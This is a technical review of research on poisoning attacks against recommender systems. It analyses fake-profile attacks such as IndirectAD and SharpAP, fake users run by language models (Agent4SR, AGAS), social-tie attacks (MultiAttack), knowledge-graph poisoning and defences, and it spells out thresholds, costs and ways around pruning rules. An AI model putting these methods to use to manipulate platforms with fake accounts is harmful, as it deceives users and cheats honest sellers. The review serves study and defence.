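*IndirectAD* tries to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. Many users have no history that connects them to the target item, so the attacker first looks for a "trigger item" that is easier to promote to the chosen audience. The attacker tests each candidate with one round of optimisation on a surrogate model and picks the one that gains most. The fake profiles then contain both the trigger and the target, and the attacker adjusts their other items to promote the two together. The recommender learns that people who choose the trigger also choose the target. This is close to a bandwagon attack, except that the attacker chooses the selected item by calculation rather than by fame. When the trigger was chosen by its current popularity with the audience, the hit ratio roughly halved.

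The main test used Amazon Books data from 21,965 users and gave the attacker ten fake accounts. That is about 0.05% of all users, because the nominal budget of 0.1% counts only the half whose data the attacker could see. For a group of users with similar tastes, the attack raised the hit ratio at 20 from zero to 1.14% against a matrix factorisation model called WRMF. With an earlier attack that promotes the target directly, the ratio stayed at zero. All the percentages for this group are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests it had 1,050 people, twelve of whom were recommended the target.

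IndirectAD's margin over the earlier attack is less certain than it appears from the main comparison. When the audience was randomly chosen users instead of a group of similar users, the earlier attack again scored zero in one table and IndirectAD scored 0.40%. In a later experiment with the same data, model, budget and type of audience, the earlier attack scored 0.31% and IndirectAD 0.74%. With five fake accounts, the figures were 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference no larger than the spread between runs.

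The MovieLens-1M results are also hard to interpret at the lowest budget, a single fake account. The reported gains are 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, but the two sets of results without any attack, which should be the same, differ by up to 0.6 points.

### Attacks that survive a change of model

Fake data optimised for a surrogate model may work less well on the real recommender. Xie and colleagues measured this drop in effectiveness for RevAdv, an established attack that uses WRMF as its surrogate. With 1% fake users on MovieLens-1M, RevAdv raised the hit ratio at 10 by 32% when the targeted recommender also used WRMF, but by only 16% to 22% when the recommender used one of three other models.

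SharpAP adds a step to attacks that use a surrogate model. After training the surrogate on the current false data, it shifts the model's parameters a short distance in the direction that most weakens the attack. It then adjusts the false data to work against the shifted model, and repeats the cycle. Data that still works after such shifts should depend less on the details of one model.

A short derivation supports the idea. Let F(θ) measure how far the attack falls short on a model with parameters θ. If θ* are the surrogate's parameters and θᵥ the victim's, and the two are at most ε apart, then

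F(θᵥ) ≤ F(θ*) + ε‖∇F(θ*)‖ + ½cε².

The gradient ∇F(θ*) describes how steeply F changes near the surrogate, and c limits how fast that slope can vary. Ordinary attacks reduce only the first term on the right, while SharpAP reduces both.

The bound depends on the victim's parameters being close to the surrogate's. Xie and colleagues consider this reasonable because models trained on the same data should end up with roughly similar parameters. That is doubtful even for two matrix factorisation models, because rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged. Two models can therefore make identical recommendations with parameters that are far apart.

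The experiments are stronger evidence for the method than the bound is. The next table shows hit ratios at 20 on MovieLens-1M, with 60 fake users and WRMF as the surrogate model. LightGCN is a graph neural network, and SGL adds another training objective to it.

| Victim | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Bayesian personalised ranking | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
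| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The improvement is largest on some of the models that the attacker didn't train on, as the theory predicts. Xie and colleagues write that SharpAP raises the hit ratio by 48% on Bayesian personalised ranking and 27% on WRMF, but in their table those are gains over no attack. The gains over RevAdv alone are 30% and 5%.

When LightGCN, a more elaborate model, replaced WRMF as the surrogate, RevAdv became more effective against LightGCN itself but less effective against the other models in the table. Lengthening the fake profiles strengthened the attack up to a point, after which extra items weakened it. Unpopular targets remained difficult to promote. In a separate test against WRMF, RevAdv with SharpAP raised their hit ratio from 0.26% to 0.53%, while the hit ratio of popular targets rose from 8.7% to 12.2%.

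### Fake users run by language models

Computed attacks need genuine data to train a surrogate. Agent4SR, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, uses a language model's general knowledge instead. From the target's title and category, GPT-4o-mini describes the item and then invents a person who would like it, with an age, an occupation, interests and rating habits. A second prompt checks that this person really would choose the target, and a third picks a varied set of people from the candidates. Each fake user then goes through batches of items, choosing and rating them to suit the invented tastes and earlier choices. The filler items therefore reflect a coherent personality. (The agents can also write reviews, which matter only to recommenders that read them.)

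With 5% fake users (172 accounts for the books dataset), Agent4SR's hit ratio on books against standard matrix factorisation was 18.91%, compared with 18.86% for the segment attack, which needs no language model. Agent4SR had a clearer lead on car products (6.2% against 3.2%) but did worse than the segment attack on pet supplies (9.3% against 11.6%). Against the neural model, it beat every hand-built attack on all three datasets. Genuine users with short histories were more susceptible, probably because the system has little evidence of what they like.

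These datasets are small, with 880 to 3,441 users, and the budget is five times the usual 1%. Gu and colleagues also had to simulate which items the platform would show each fake user, and they based this on popularity.

AGAS, which Nguyen and colleagues published in September 2026, manages fake users as a group, whereas in Agent4SR each one acts independently. In each of 18 rounds, a coordinating language model assigns every account a role: test how the recommender responds, rate ordinary items, promote the target or do nothing. It tracks the target's position in the lists its accounts receive, and reduces the promotion if the platform seems to be discarding their ratings. It also uses the early rounds to guess the type of recommender. If direct promotion has little effect, it treats the recommender as graph-based and uses "bridge items", which connect the target to genuine users much as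 a trigger item does.

Against matrix factorisation on MovieLens-100k, AGAS raised the hit ratio at 10 for unpopular films from 0.18% to 4.00%. AgentSA, a closely related attack by the team behind Agent4SR, reached 1.27%. On Amazon data, AGAS raised the ratio from 0.04% to 1.61%. An AGAS run took about 24 minutes, and simulated detectors caught far fewer of its accounts than those of earlier attacks.

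AGAS's threefold lead over AgentSA shrinks in a separate comparison where both attacks use the same language model. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.15% and AgentSA 3.44%. With Gemma 2 2B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, the figures were 2.24% and 1.78%. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why AgentSA does so much better in this comparison. They also don't state the share of fake users in their main results, although they separately test shares from 0.5% to 3%.

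### What the attacks cost and what they assume

Hit ratios from such different experiments are hard to compare, but most can be converted to numbers of people. The next table does this for one result from each recent attack. The counts are approximate and assume that the published percentages cover all the users in the third column.

| Source and attack | Fake accounts | Genuine users tested | Users shown a target, before and after | Information the attacker uses |
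|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, Agent4SR on books | 172 | 3,441 | Not reported; 650 | The target's title and category, and the items shown to fake users |
| *IndirectAD*, Amazon Books | 10 | 1,050 of 21,965 | 0; 12 | The histories of half the users |
| Xie and colleagues, strongest SharpAP version against LightGCN, Amazon-book | 526 | 52,643 | 83; 109 | The histories of all genuine users |
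| Nguyen and colleagues, AGAS on MovieLens-100k | Not stated | 943 | 2; 38 | Genuine ratings, and feedback after every round |

In the Amazon-book test, each of the 526 fake users interacted with up to 57 items, so the attack used about 30,000 false records to reach 26 more people. At the price of bought likes given earlier, those records would cost about €30, plus the cost of the accounts. If only purchases counted, the attack would need more than 1,000 purchases for each additional person. Amazon-book has 91,599 items, compared with 3,232 in the MovieLens-1M tests, so a target competes with far more items for a place in the top 20. Experiments on small film datasets therefore probably exaggerate what a 1% budget can do in a large shop.

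Xie and colleagues note that attackers can collect users' histories through open interfaces or from public profiles. If a platform keeps these histories private, SharpAP and LOKI would have to use data from elsewhere. *IndirectAD* requires only part of the data, but from the same platform or a closely related one, and the paper expects a weaker effect with data from an unrelated platform. It also cautions that its results on public datasets are not direct evidence about large commercial systems, which check new accounts and look for automated behaviour.

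Agent4SR needs the least information of the four, but its results come from the highest known ratio of fake accounts to users, which would mean 500,000 fake accounts on a platform with ten million users. AGAS appears to avoid this trade-off between information and accounts, since its coordinator learns from the recommendations that its own accounts receive. However, its 18 rounds depend on the recommender responding to new ratings between rounds. On a platform that retrains once a day, a campaign that took 24 minutes in the laboratory would last more than two weeks, and the platform could inspect the accounts throughout.

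## Laboratory experiments on social ties and item graphs

The fake accounts in those experiments could reach genuine users only through the items the accounts rated. If a recommender also learns from a social network, fake accounts can connect to genuine users directly. Some experiments suggest that this makes attacks stronger, but one suggests that social ties protect the system.

### How a false tie spreads

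In the simplest social recommender, Ana's friend signal is the average of her friends' vectors. If she has four genuine friends and one fake one, the fake supplies a fifth of that signal. For a user with fifty genuine friends, one fake friend supplies about 2%.

A graph neural network repeats the averaging, so a fake account can influence users beyond its own friends. Suppose that in each round a user's new vector is half the old one and half the average of the friends' vectors. After one round, the fake account makes up 10% of Ana's vector. Ana is one of Ben's four friends, so in the second round her vector makes up a quarter of his friend average. The fake account therefore makes up 2.5% of that average, even though it has never contacted Ben. Trained networks also rescale the vectors in each round, which changes the exact shares.

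The earlier three-signal example shows how an attacker could exploit this. Friends' activity had a weight of 0.3 and stood at 0.10, and the item's score needed to rise by 0.11 to enter the user's list. Raising the score that much through friends alone requires a friend signal of about 0.47. If the user has four genuine friends, three fake friends who click on the item are enough, because the average becomes (0.4 + 3) / 7 = 0.49. If the user has fifty genuine friends, the attacker needs 35 fake ones. Sparse data thus creates the same weakness in the social graph as in the ratings table, because the users with few ties, who gain most from social data, are also the easiest to mislead with it.

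How hard it is to create a false tie depends on which way influence flows. On a service with one-sided following, a fake account can follow a user without her consent, but if the recommender draws only on the people she follows, this has no effect until she follows back. A one-sided follow is enough in systems that treat every tie as mutual, or that infer shared tastes from the fact that two accounts follow the same people. Where friendship needs acceptance, the attacker has to persuade each user, a step that most simulations leave out. The cost of an attack then depends more on the acceptance rate than on the price of accounts.

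### MultiAttack: choosing items and ties together

*Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) presents MultiAttack, an untargeted attack on social recommenders. An earlier attack on such systems, cited in the paper and dated 2019, promoted chosen items and required full knowledge of the model. MultiAttack works without knowledge of the model or users' interaction records, but the attacker can see each item's popularity and the social graph, which services such as Quora make public.

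Wang and colleagues first ran small tests, adding ten fake users to a graph-based recommender. In one, they sorted the items into nine groups by popularity and filled the fake profiles from one group at a time. Profiles filled with rarely used items did the most damage, while those filled with the most popular items could improve the recommendations. A plausible reason is that one fake listener provides a third of the evidence about an item with two genuine listeners, but only confirms what the model has already learned about a famous band.

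In the other test, they divided the social network into communities and compared three kinds of tie. Ties that linked a fake user to several communities did more harm than random ties or ties within one community. On Ciao, a product review site, ties within one community improved the recommendations considerably. People in the same community tend to have similar tastes, so a false tie inside it still carries some useful information.

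The full attack trains three software agents by reinforcement learning. At each of 30 steps, two of them must choose different communities, and each then picks a person from its community for the fake account to befriend. The third picks an item from the least popular 10%. A shared evaluator scores their choices based on the whole profile, so the agents learn which combinations work. Dividing the choices among three agents also makes the search manageable. On the smallest dataset, a single agent choosing one item and two users at a time would have about 63 billion options at every step.

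An untargeted attacker has no target item to look for in recommendations and, without users' records, can't measure recommendation quality directly. MultiAttack therefore uses 50 "spy" accounts and counts the rarely used items recommended to them. Wang and colleagues justify this measure by observing that, during ordinary training, the share of rarely used items in users' lists fell below 30% as the recommender improved. They acknowledge that recommending such items can also help people discover new things.

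They tested the attack on Ciao, the music service LastFM (1,892 users) and the review site Epinions (40,163 users). They added fake users equal to 2% of genuine users on LastFM (about 38 accounts) and Ciao (about 148), and 0.5% on Epinions (about 201). The table shows NDCG at 5 for a three-layer graph neural network that was not retrained after the attack, which makes this an evasion attack. Lower values mean more damage.

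| Attack | Items in fake profiles | Ties | LastFM | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.1493 | 0.0992 | 0.1458 |
| PopAttack | Most popular | Random | 0.1532 | 0.1001 | 0.1435 |
| ColdAttack | Rarely used | Random | 0.1446 | 0.0979 | 0.1192 |
| RandomAttack | Random | Random | 0.1407 | 0.0974 | 0.1181 |
| DegreeAttack | Random | Well-connected users | 0.1409 | 0.0936 | 0.1332 |
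| PoisonRec, adapted | Learned by one agent | Learned by the same agent | 0.1407 | 0.0966 | 0.1161 |
| MultiAttack-Social | Random | Learned, across communities | 0.1217 | 0.0875 | 0.1303 |
| MultiAttack | Learned, rarely used | Learned, across communities | 0.1127 | 0.0823 | 0.1042 |

MultiAttack reduced NDCG by 25% on LastFM, 17% on Ciao and 29% on Epinions. A two-agent version did about as well, and slightly better on Epinions (0.1038).

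RandomAttack and MultiAttack-Social both choose items at random, so the difference between them comes from the ties. On LastFM, learned ties lowered the score by 0.019 more than random ones, about half of MultiAttack's total effect. On Epinions, learned ties and ties to well-connected users both did less harm than random ones. The averaging example may explain the result for well-connected users, since one fake friend has little effect on someone who already has many friends. Learned ties helped the attacker on Epinions only when combined with learned items, which fits Wang and colleagues' claim that the two have to be coordinated.

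The table gives less support to the claim about rarely used items. ColdAttack and RandomAttack both use random ties, but ColdAttack did slightly less damage on all three datasets, though the differences may be noise. In a separate test that removed one component at a time, MultiAttack became weaker when its agents could choose from the whole catalogue, so rarely used items may help only when the attacker selects them carefully.

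### What changes when the model retrains

The damage was much smaller in systems that retrained on the poisoned data. On LastFM, SocialLGN, a graph neural network that combines ratings with social ties, had its NDCG at 5 fall 3%, from 0.2946 to 0.2851. The score for SBPR, an older social method without a neural network, fell 5%, from 0.2084 to 0.1990. On Ciao, SocialLGN's score fell 11%, from 0.0313 to 0.0280. The simpler attacks hardly changed any of these scores, and DegreeAttack slightly improved SBPR's recommendations.

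Retraining could plausibly help the defender. A fixed network applies its learned weights to all the ties in the data, including false ones. During retraining, the network is still fitted to the choices of genuine users, who outnumber the fake ones fifty to one, so ties that make predictions of those choices worse should lose influence. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the retrained models also had different designs and scored differently even without an attack. SocialLGN scored about twice as high as the fixed model on LastFM but only about a third as high on Ciao, and SBPR scored about 1.4 times as high on LastFM. A fair comparison would measure the same network before and after retraining.

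On LastFM, Wang and colleagues also ran a detector that flags accounts whose ties and behaviour differ from those of other users. It caught 6% of MultiAttack's accounts, 4% of RandomAttack's, 22% of the adapted PoisonRec's and 24% of DegreeAttack's. Fake accounts therefore seem easier to detect when they have ties to popular users than when their ties are spread across communities. Adversarial training weakened the simpler attacks, but MultiAttack still reduced the quality of recommendations.

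The attack needs more than its stated budget suggests. On LastFM, it uses 50 spy accounts in addition to 38 fake users, which together equal nearly 5% of the number of genuine users. Each fake user chooses up to 60 people to befriend, for a total of up to 2,280 choices in a network of 1,892 people. The simulation has no acceptance step, so every choice becomes a tie. If only one request in ten succeeded, the attacker would need to send far more, and platforms that limit mass following would have more chances to notice.

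### False links between items

An attacker can link two products in an item graph without anyone's consent by having a few accounts view or buy both. The trigger items in *IndirectAD* rely on the same kind of association.

The number of false visits an attacker needs depends on how the system scores links between products. Suppose a popular camera has 1,000 visitors, and its page lists the five products that share the most visitors with it. If the fifth shares 40, an attacker needs 41 false joint visits to take its place. Counting shared visitors favours popular products, so many systems divide the count by the square root of the two products' visitor numbers multiplied together. If the fifth product has 400 visitors, its link then scores 40 / √(1,000 × 400) = 0.063. An obscure product with ten genuine visitors, none of whom looked at the camera, passes that score after only nine false joint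 visits, since 9 / √(1,009 × 19) = 0.065. Requiring a minimum number of shared visitors would remove this advantage for the attacker, but genuine new products would then have to wait for their links.

In a graph neural network, a false item link works much like a false social tie. It moves the target's vector towards the camera's, so the target's score rises for everyone whose vector matches the camera's. An attacker can combine the two by having fake accounts befriend camera enthusiasts and then view the camera and the target.

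### Several sellers at once

Most of these experiments assume a single attacker. In a real marketplace, a seller who buys false ratings may face a competitor who does the same. Yeh and colleagues studied this case, letting each seller poison interaction records, social ties and links between items.

They treat the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond to what the leader has done. If the leader's false data is x and a single rival's is y, the problem is

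x* = arg max U₁(x, y*(x)), where y*(x) = arg max U₂(x, y).

U₁ and U₂ measure how well each seller's item does after the recommender has trained on everyone's data. In an invented example, false five-star ratings raise an item's hit ratio from 10% to 20%, but a rival can respond with one-star ratings that reduce it to 12%. False ties and item links raise it only to 17%, but they are harder to counteract, so the rival's best response still leaves it at 15%. An attacker who anticipates the rival's response therefore chooses the ties and links, while one who ignores rivals chooses the ratings.

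Real attacks have far too many options to list, so Yeh and colleagues use gradients. For a leader who anticipates the response, the gradient has two parts:

dU₁/dx = ∂U₁/∂x + (∂U₁/∂y) × (dy*/dx).

The first part is the direct benefit of changing the false data, and an attack designed for a single seller includes only this part. The second accounts for how the rival will respond and how much that response will hurt. Both parts also depend on how the recommender retrains, so the attack, called MSOPDS, uses a surrogate model to calculate the effect of each possible false action. Ratings and ties are discrete (a tie either exists or doesn't), whereas gradients describe small continuous changes. As Yeh explains, the method therefore uses projection, which in general means moving a calculated result back to the nearest permitted choice.

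Against one opponent, MSOPDS outperformed earlier attacks by up to 10.6% in the target's average predicted rating and up to 11.4% in hit ratio at 3. These maximum gains are relative to other attacks, so they show a benefit from better planning but don't measure how much easier the extra data sources make manipulation.

The game also assumes that the leader can predict the rivals' responses, which requires knowing roughly what they want and can afford. Sellers who manipulate a recommender have good reason to hide what they do, so the leader could easily base a plan on a wrong guess. *Popularity Ratio Maximization* (2023) discusses a similar difficulty in marketing, where competing products each pick people to start recommending them to friends. It gives bounds on a new product's popularity relative to its rivals when the seller knows their promotions, and uses game theory when sellers can't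 see one another's promotions.

### Trust links as protection

Stefanopoulos, Chatterjee and Zehmakan (2025), in *A First Principles Approach to Trust-Based Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, found that social ties can protect a recommender. They used data from Epinions, where users could mark other reviewers as trusted. Earlier trust-based systems gave more weight to the opinions of people a user trusts, or passed trust along a chain, so that if Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Chloe, Chloe's ratings count a little for Ana.

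The experiments used simple recommenders built from three kinds of information (trust links, ratings and similarity between items), separately and in combination. Most are neighbourhood methods that use the ratings of everyone who has rated the item, weighted by each person's similarity to the user. Similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of things two people have in common divided by the number that either has. The trust version counts trusted neighbours and the ratings version counts rated items, ignoring the scores. Another method follows trust links at random from the user until it reaches someone who has rated the item.

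The attack added 150 fake accounts, about 5% of the network in the test. Each gave every item one star and trusted a celebrity (the tenth most trusted user), who trusted it in return. The table shows the mean error in predicted ratings, in stars.

| Information used | Error before | Error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, random walk | 1.14 | 1.21 | 6% |
| Trust, weighted average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 12% |
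| All three kinds | 1.07 | 1.23 | 16% |
| Ratings | 1.02 | 1.24 | 22% |
| Ratings and trust | 1.00 | 1.25 | 25% |
| Ratings and item similarity | 1.05 | 1.32 | 26% |

The methods that used only trust were least affected. Stefanopoulos and colleagues conclude that trust structures are hard to manipulate, but this attack was very weak against the trust links, though close to ideal against the ratings. Suppose Ana has rated eight of ten items. A fake account that rated all ten has a similarity of 8/10 = 0.8 with her, more than most genuine users would have. If she trusts 20 people, including the celebrity, the same fake account shares only one of those 20 trusted neighbours, a similarity of 0.05. If she doesn't trust the celebrity, the similarity is zero. A fake account that trusted the same 20 people as Ana would have a similarity of 1, and if the system counts outgoing trust, nobody would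 have to trust it back.

Relying on trust for protection also reduced accuracy. On two film review sites, FilmTrust and CiaoDVD, the trust-only average had errors of 1.14 and 1.73 stars, compared with 0.67 and 0.58 for ratings alone. It did worse there than a method that picks at random from the ratings an item has already received. The attack test used only Epinions, the dataset on which trust predicted ratings best. The random walk also had the highest error of the six methods before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose.

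The important comparison for heterogeneous recommenders is between ratings alone and ratings with trust. Adding trust didn't reduce the damage. The attack increased the error by 25% with trust and by 22% with ratings alone, and the final errors were almost the same. Using all three kinds of information reduced the increase to 16%, but the error after the attack was only 0.01 stars lower than with ratings alone, which is negligible when errors varied by about 0.2 stars. Trust helped when it replaced the ratings that the attacker had falsified. When a system adds trust similarity to rating similarity, fake accounts keep the weight their ratings give them.

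These results are compatible with those for MultiAttack because the two experiments test different things. Stefanopoulos and colleagues hold the attack fixed and compare recommenders with and without social data. Wang and colleagues compare attacks on recommenders that all use social data, so their results can't show whether removing the ties would have made those systems safer. The false ties also differ, since MultiAttack places its accounts directly among many users' friends, where averaging gives them immediate influence, while the Epinions accounts all cluster around one celebrity.

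*VenomRec* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for recommenders that combine different kinds of item content. Agreement between sources often reduces the effect of false data in one of them, but an attacker who falsifies several sources consistently can still manipulate the recommendations. One fake account can both rate items and befriend users, so an attacker could coordinate false ratings and social ties with little extra expense.

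### Removing suspicious ties

A platform could prune its social graph by deleting doubtful ties before the recommender uses them. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Stefanopoulos and colleagues tested this, but the similarity measure on Epinions shows how it might work. The modified version of this measure counts the tie between two connected people as well as the friends they share. The platform could, for example, remove every tie with a value below 0.1.

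Ana has 14 friends, including a MultiAttack account with 60 friends scattered across communities. If Ana and that account have no friends in common, their tie scores 1/74, or 0.014, and the platform deletes it. Her friend Chloe has 13 friends, four of whom are also Ana's friends, so their tie scores 5/23, or 0.22, and stays. Deleting low-scoring ties would also disconnect the 150 fake accounts on Epinions from the celebrity they are linked to, because they share no neighbours with that user.

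Pruning would also delete many genuine ties. A fan and a celebrity with hundreds of followers share a tiny fraction of their neighbours. A newcomer whose only friend is Ana scores 1/15, or 0.067, the same as a fake account whose only friend is Ana. Pruning would therefore remove the social data of new users, who need it most because they have no ratings yet. A softer rule would reduce the weight of doubtful ties instead of deleting them, but the platform would still have to treat newcomers and new fake accounts alike.

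An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by joining a group of mutual friends. A fake account that befriends Ana and five of her friends scores 6/15, or 0.40, nearly twice Chloe's score. Having to join a group makes the attack harder where ties need acceptance, and it pushes an untargeted attacker towards ties within a community, which did less harm than cross-community ties in the MultiAttack tests. The rule is less useful against a seller who wants to promote a product to one audience, since a tight group with similar tastes is what that seller wants. More varied attacks could promote a product to more communities, however. Li, Di and Chen found in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* that existing attacks through fake profiles lacked diversity, and so tended to promote the target in only one community.

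A platform should choose its detection rule by how well it works after attackers have adapted to it. *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (2018) models this as a Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first, the reverse of the game between sellers. The platform sets a detector for each account in the network. The attacker, who is assumed to know all the settings, then chooses where to release harmful content and how to disguise it. The platform picks the settings that let legitimate content spread as widely as possible while limiting how far the best-disguised harmful content can spread. The model covers posts spreading between people, so applying it to a recommender would mean replacing that spread with the effect of false ties on rankings, and recalculating the effect for every rule the platform considers.

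## Laboratory experiments on knowledge graphs and data from other platforms

A platform that removes links from its own social graph has the records it needs to judge each link. It has much less information about data from outside sources, such as a knowledge graph copied from a public database or ratings from another company's users.

A knowledge graph can help an attacker in two ways. The attacker can use it as a public guide to which items belong together when composing believable fake profiles. If the graph accepts contributions from outsiders, the attacker can also falsify its facts. Checking the graph's facts does nothing to stop the first kind, a guided attack, because the graph stays accurate and all the false data consists of ratings or clicks.

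### Using the graph as a guide

Classic fake profiles contain random filler items, so a profile that gives a Norwegian crime drama a high rating may include nothing similar. In *SAShA*, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2020) used features from a knowledge graph to strengthen such profiles, and report that this made attacks on standard collaborative filtering more effective on two datasets. Their follow-up, *Semantics-Aware Shilling Attacks against collaborative recommender systems via Knowledge Graphs*, attributes the success of collaborative filtering to the correlations it finds in users' behaviour. Related filler items probably work because they place the target among items that the same people already choose together.

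The attacker still has to decide which items count as related. Merra, Anelli and colleagues use two measures for this in *Empowering shilling attacks with Katz and Exclusivity-based relatedness*. Katz relatedness adds up all the paths between two items in the graph, giving longer paths less weight. Exclusivity gives more weight to links that few other items have. In its usual form, a link scores 1 divided by (the item's links of that type + the other entity's links of that type − 1). For a film with one director, who has made ten films, the link scores 1/(1 + 10 − 1) = 0.1. For a film with two genres, one of which covers 1,000 films, the link to that genre scores 1/(2 + 1,000 − 1), or about 0.001. A shared director therefore counts far more towards the relatedness of two films than a shared genre.

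### KGAttack, step by step

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, present KGAttack, a program that learns which related items to put in fake profiles. It builds each profile one item at a time, starting with the target.

It first uses a method called TransE to give every entity and relation type in the graph a vector. TransE adjusts these vectors until the vector for a film plus the vector for "directed by" is close to the vector for the film's director. A graph neural network then combines each item's vector with those of its neighbours. Another network processes the items already in the fake profile, in order, and summarises them in a single vector.

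The program then narrows its choice of the next item by picking an "anchor" from the profile, either the target or an item it added earlier, and considering only items within two links of the anchor in the graph. On MovieLens-1M, this reduces the pool from 3,532 films to 200. If the anchor were always the target, the program would keep choosing from the same part of the graph, even when better items lay elsewhere. In the tests, letting the program choose the anchor most of the time usually worked better.

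After completing three profiles, the program adds them to the recommender and checks the recommendations that 50 spy accounts receive. The share of spy accounts that are shown the target is the reward for all three profiles. The program adjusts its choices to increase this reward and builds the next three, up to 75 fake users.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on films (MovieLens-1M), books (Book-Crossing) and music (Last.FM), with facts from Microsoft's Satori knowledge graph. They promoted ten items that each had fewer than ten interactions. The table gives hit ratios at 20 for an evasion attack on PinSage, a graph neural network whose parameters stayed fixed.

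| Attack | Other items in the fake profile | Films | Books | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% | 19.1% | 19.3% |
| TargetAttack | Random | 46.4% | 70.6% | 24.2% |
| TargetAttack-KG | Random, from the target's surroundings in the graph | 39.8% | 86.2% | 28.2% |
| PoisonRec | Learned from feedback | 61.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| PoisonRec-KG | Learned from feedback, with the graph | 62.8% | 93.0% | 43.8% |
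| KGAttack | Learned from feedback, with the graph and anchors | 67.2% | 93.4% | 45.2% |

These percentages are much higher than those in earlier sections, mainly because the test is easier. Chen and colleagues ranked the target among about 100 randomly sampled items instead of the whole catalogue. Random ordering would put it in the top 20 about 20% of the time, roughly the rate for books and music without an attack. A film ranked 600th out of 3,532 would usually make the top 20 in this test, although users would almost never scroll that far in the full list. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) released ARLib, a library of attacks and datasets, to make comparisons more uniform.

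Feedback contributed more than the graph did. KGAttack's lead over PoisonRec, which learns from feedback alone, was 6.2 percentage points for films but only 1.0 for music and 0.4 for books, or about two of the 500 test users. Without feedback, using the graph clearly helped the attacker with books but hurt with films. The film graph is much denser, with an average of 298 neighbours two links away from each item, compared with 24 for books. A random neighbour of a film is therefore less closely related to it than a random neighbour of a book is to that book.

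Chen and colleagues also ran poisoning attacks on two systems that retrained on the false data. NeuMF is a neural recommender that uses only interaction records, while KGCN also uses the knowledge graph. KGAttack beat nearly all the other attacks on both, though the paper charts these results without giving exact hit ratios. Guidance from the graph significantly improved attacks on KGCN, which Chen and colleagues attribute to KGCN's reliance on the links between items. An extra data source may therefore help an attacker who hasn't falsified any of it, because it shows which items the recommender treats as close. The two systems differ in other ways too, so a better-controlled test would compare KGCN with and without its graph.

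Attackers may no longer need a knowledge graph to choose plausible items, since a language model like the one in Agent4SR can do this from general knowledge.

### Falsifying the facts

In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) changed the knowledge graph itself to attack the vectors that methods such as TransE compute from it. Many recommenders use these vectors to describe each item.

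In a simplified model, each fact about a film pulls its vector towards a point on a line, and training places the vector at the average of those points. Suppose an obscure film has one genuine fact, which pulls it towards 0, and a seller adds a false fact naming a famous director whose films sit at 10. The film moves to 5, halfway to the famous films. If it had nine genuine facts, all pulling towards 0, the same false fact would move it only to 1. Obscure items are therefore the easiest to misplace, just as users with few friends are the easiest to mislead through false ties.

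Zhang and colleagues concentrated on making true facts look implausible. They calculated which way to move an entity's vector to make a fact look least plausible, then scored every possible change to the graph by how far it would push the vector that way. In a direct attack, they added or deleted facts about the entity itself. In an indirect attack, they changed facts about its neighbours so that training would pass the effect on to the entity. They didn't target the vectors for relations, because each type of relation appears in so many facts that a few changes barely affect its vector. Freebase, a public knowledge base, has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation.

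The experiments used 100 target facts from each of two standard collections, one from Freebase and one from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The task was link prediction, in which a model ranks all the candidates for the missing entity in a fact. The table shows how often TransE ranked the correct entity in its top ten.

| Change to the graph | WordNet: changes per target | WordNet: before / after | Freebase: changes per target | Freebase: before / after |
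|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete facts about the entity | 1 | 70% / 26% | 4 | 49% / 37% |
| Add facts about the entity | 6 | 70% / 53% | 8 | 49% / 42% |
| Delete facts about its neighbours | 5 | 70% / 68% | 20 | 49% / 44% |
| Add facts about its neighbours | 20 | 70% / 67% | 60 | 49% / 47% |

Deleting one well-chosen fact did more damage than adding six false ones. Deleting a fact at random had almost no effect on WordNet. The direct attacks did less damage to the Freebase collection, whose entities appear in more facts. For a seller, though, deletion is often harder than addition because it requires a database that lets outsiders remove facts, as openly edited ones do.

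None of these experiments measured recommendations. Zhang and colleagues argue that distorted vectors would bias any recommender that uses them, which is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how heavily the recommender weights the graph. A model that also has thousands of genuine clicks on a film may hardly react to a false director. A new film has no clicks to correct the error. Promotion also requires something different from the tested attack, since the seller wants to make a false connection look plausible rather than a true one look implausible. (A false fact can also mislead a language model that retrieves it while composing recommendations, which is a separate route.)

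### Graphs with several types of node and edge

A knowledge graph is a typed graph, meaning that its nodes and links belong to different categories. Other typed graphs combine users, products, shops and tags. Neural networks for typed graphs often use metapaths, which are fixed sequences of types. For example, the metapath film–studio–film makes films from the same studio neighbours.

This shortcut can magnify a single false link. *Robust Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which introduces a defence called RoHe, found that an attacker could fool these networks by connecting a node to a hub, a node with very many links. Suppose a film comes from a small studio with nine other films, and a false link also connects it to a major studio with 990. The film now has 999 neighbours along the metapath, 99% of them through the false link. If a network averages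 all the neighbours equally, the genuine ones would barely affect the result. A random walk would be less affected because it would choose between the two studios first, so the false one would get half the weight.

Many of these networks use attention, which learns a weight for each neighbour, but standard attention gives even implausible neighbours a little weight, and the weights of 990 of them add up. RoHe therefore removes unlikely neighbours before the network combines the rest. It estimates the chance that a random walk along the metapath would reach each neighbour and compares the two nodes' features. In the example, the chance is 1/2 × 1/9 = 0.056 for each film from the small studio and 1/2 × 1/990 = 0.0005 for each film from the major one. A cut-off between these values removes all the false neighbours, but it would also remove many genuine ones if the film really did come from a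 major studio.

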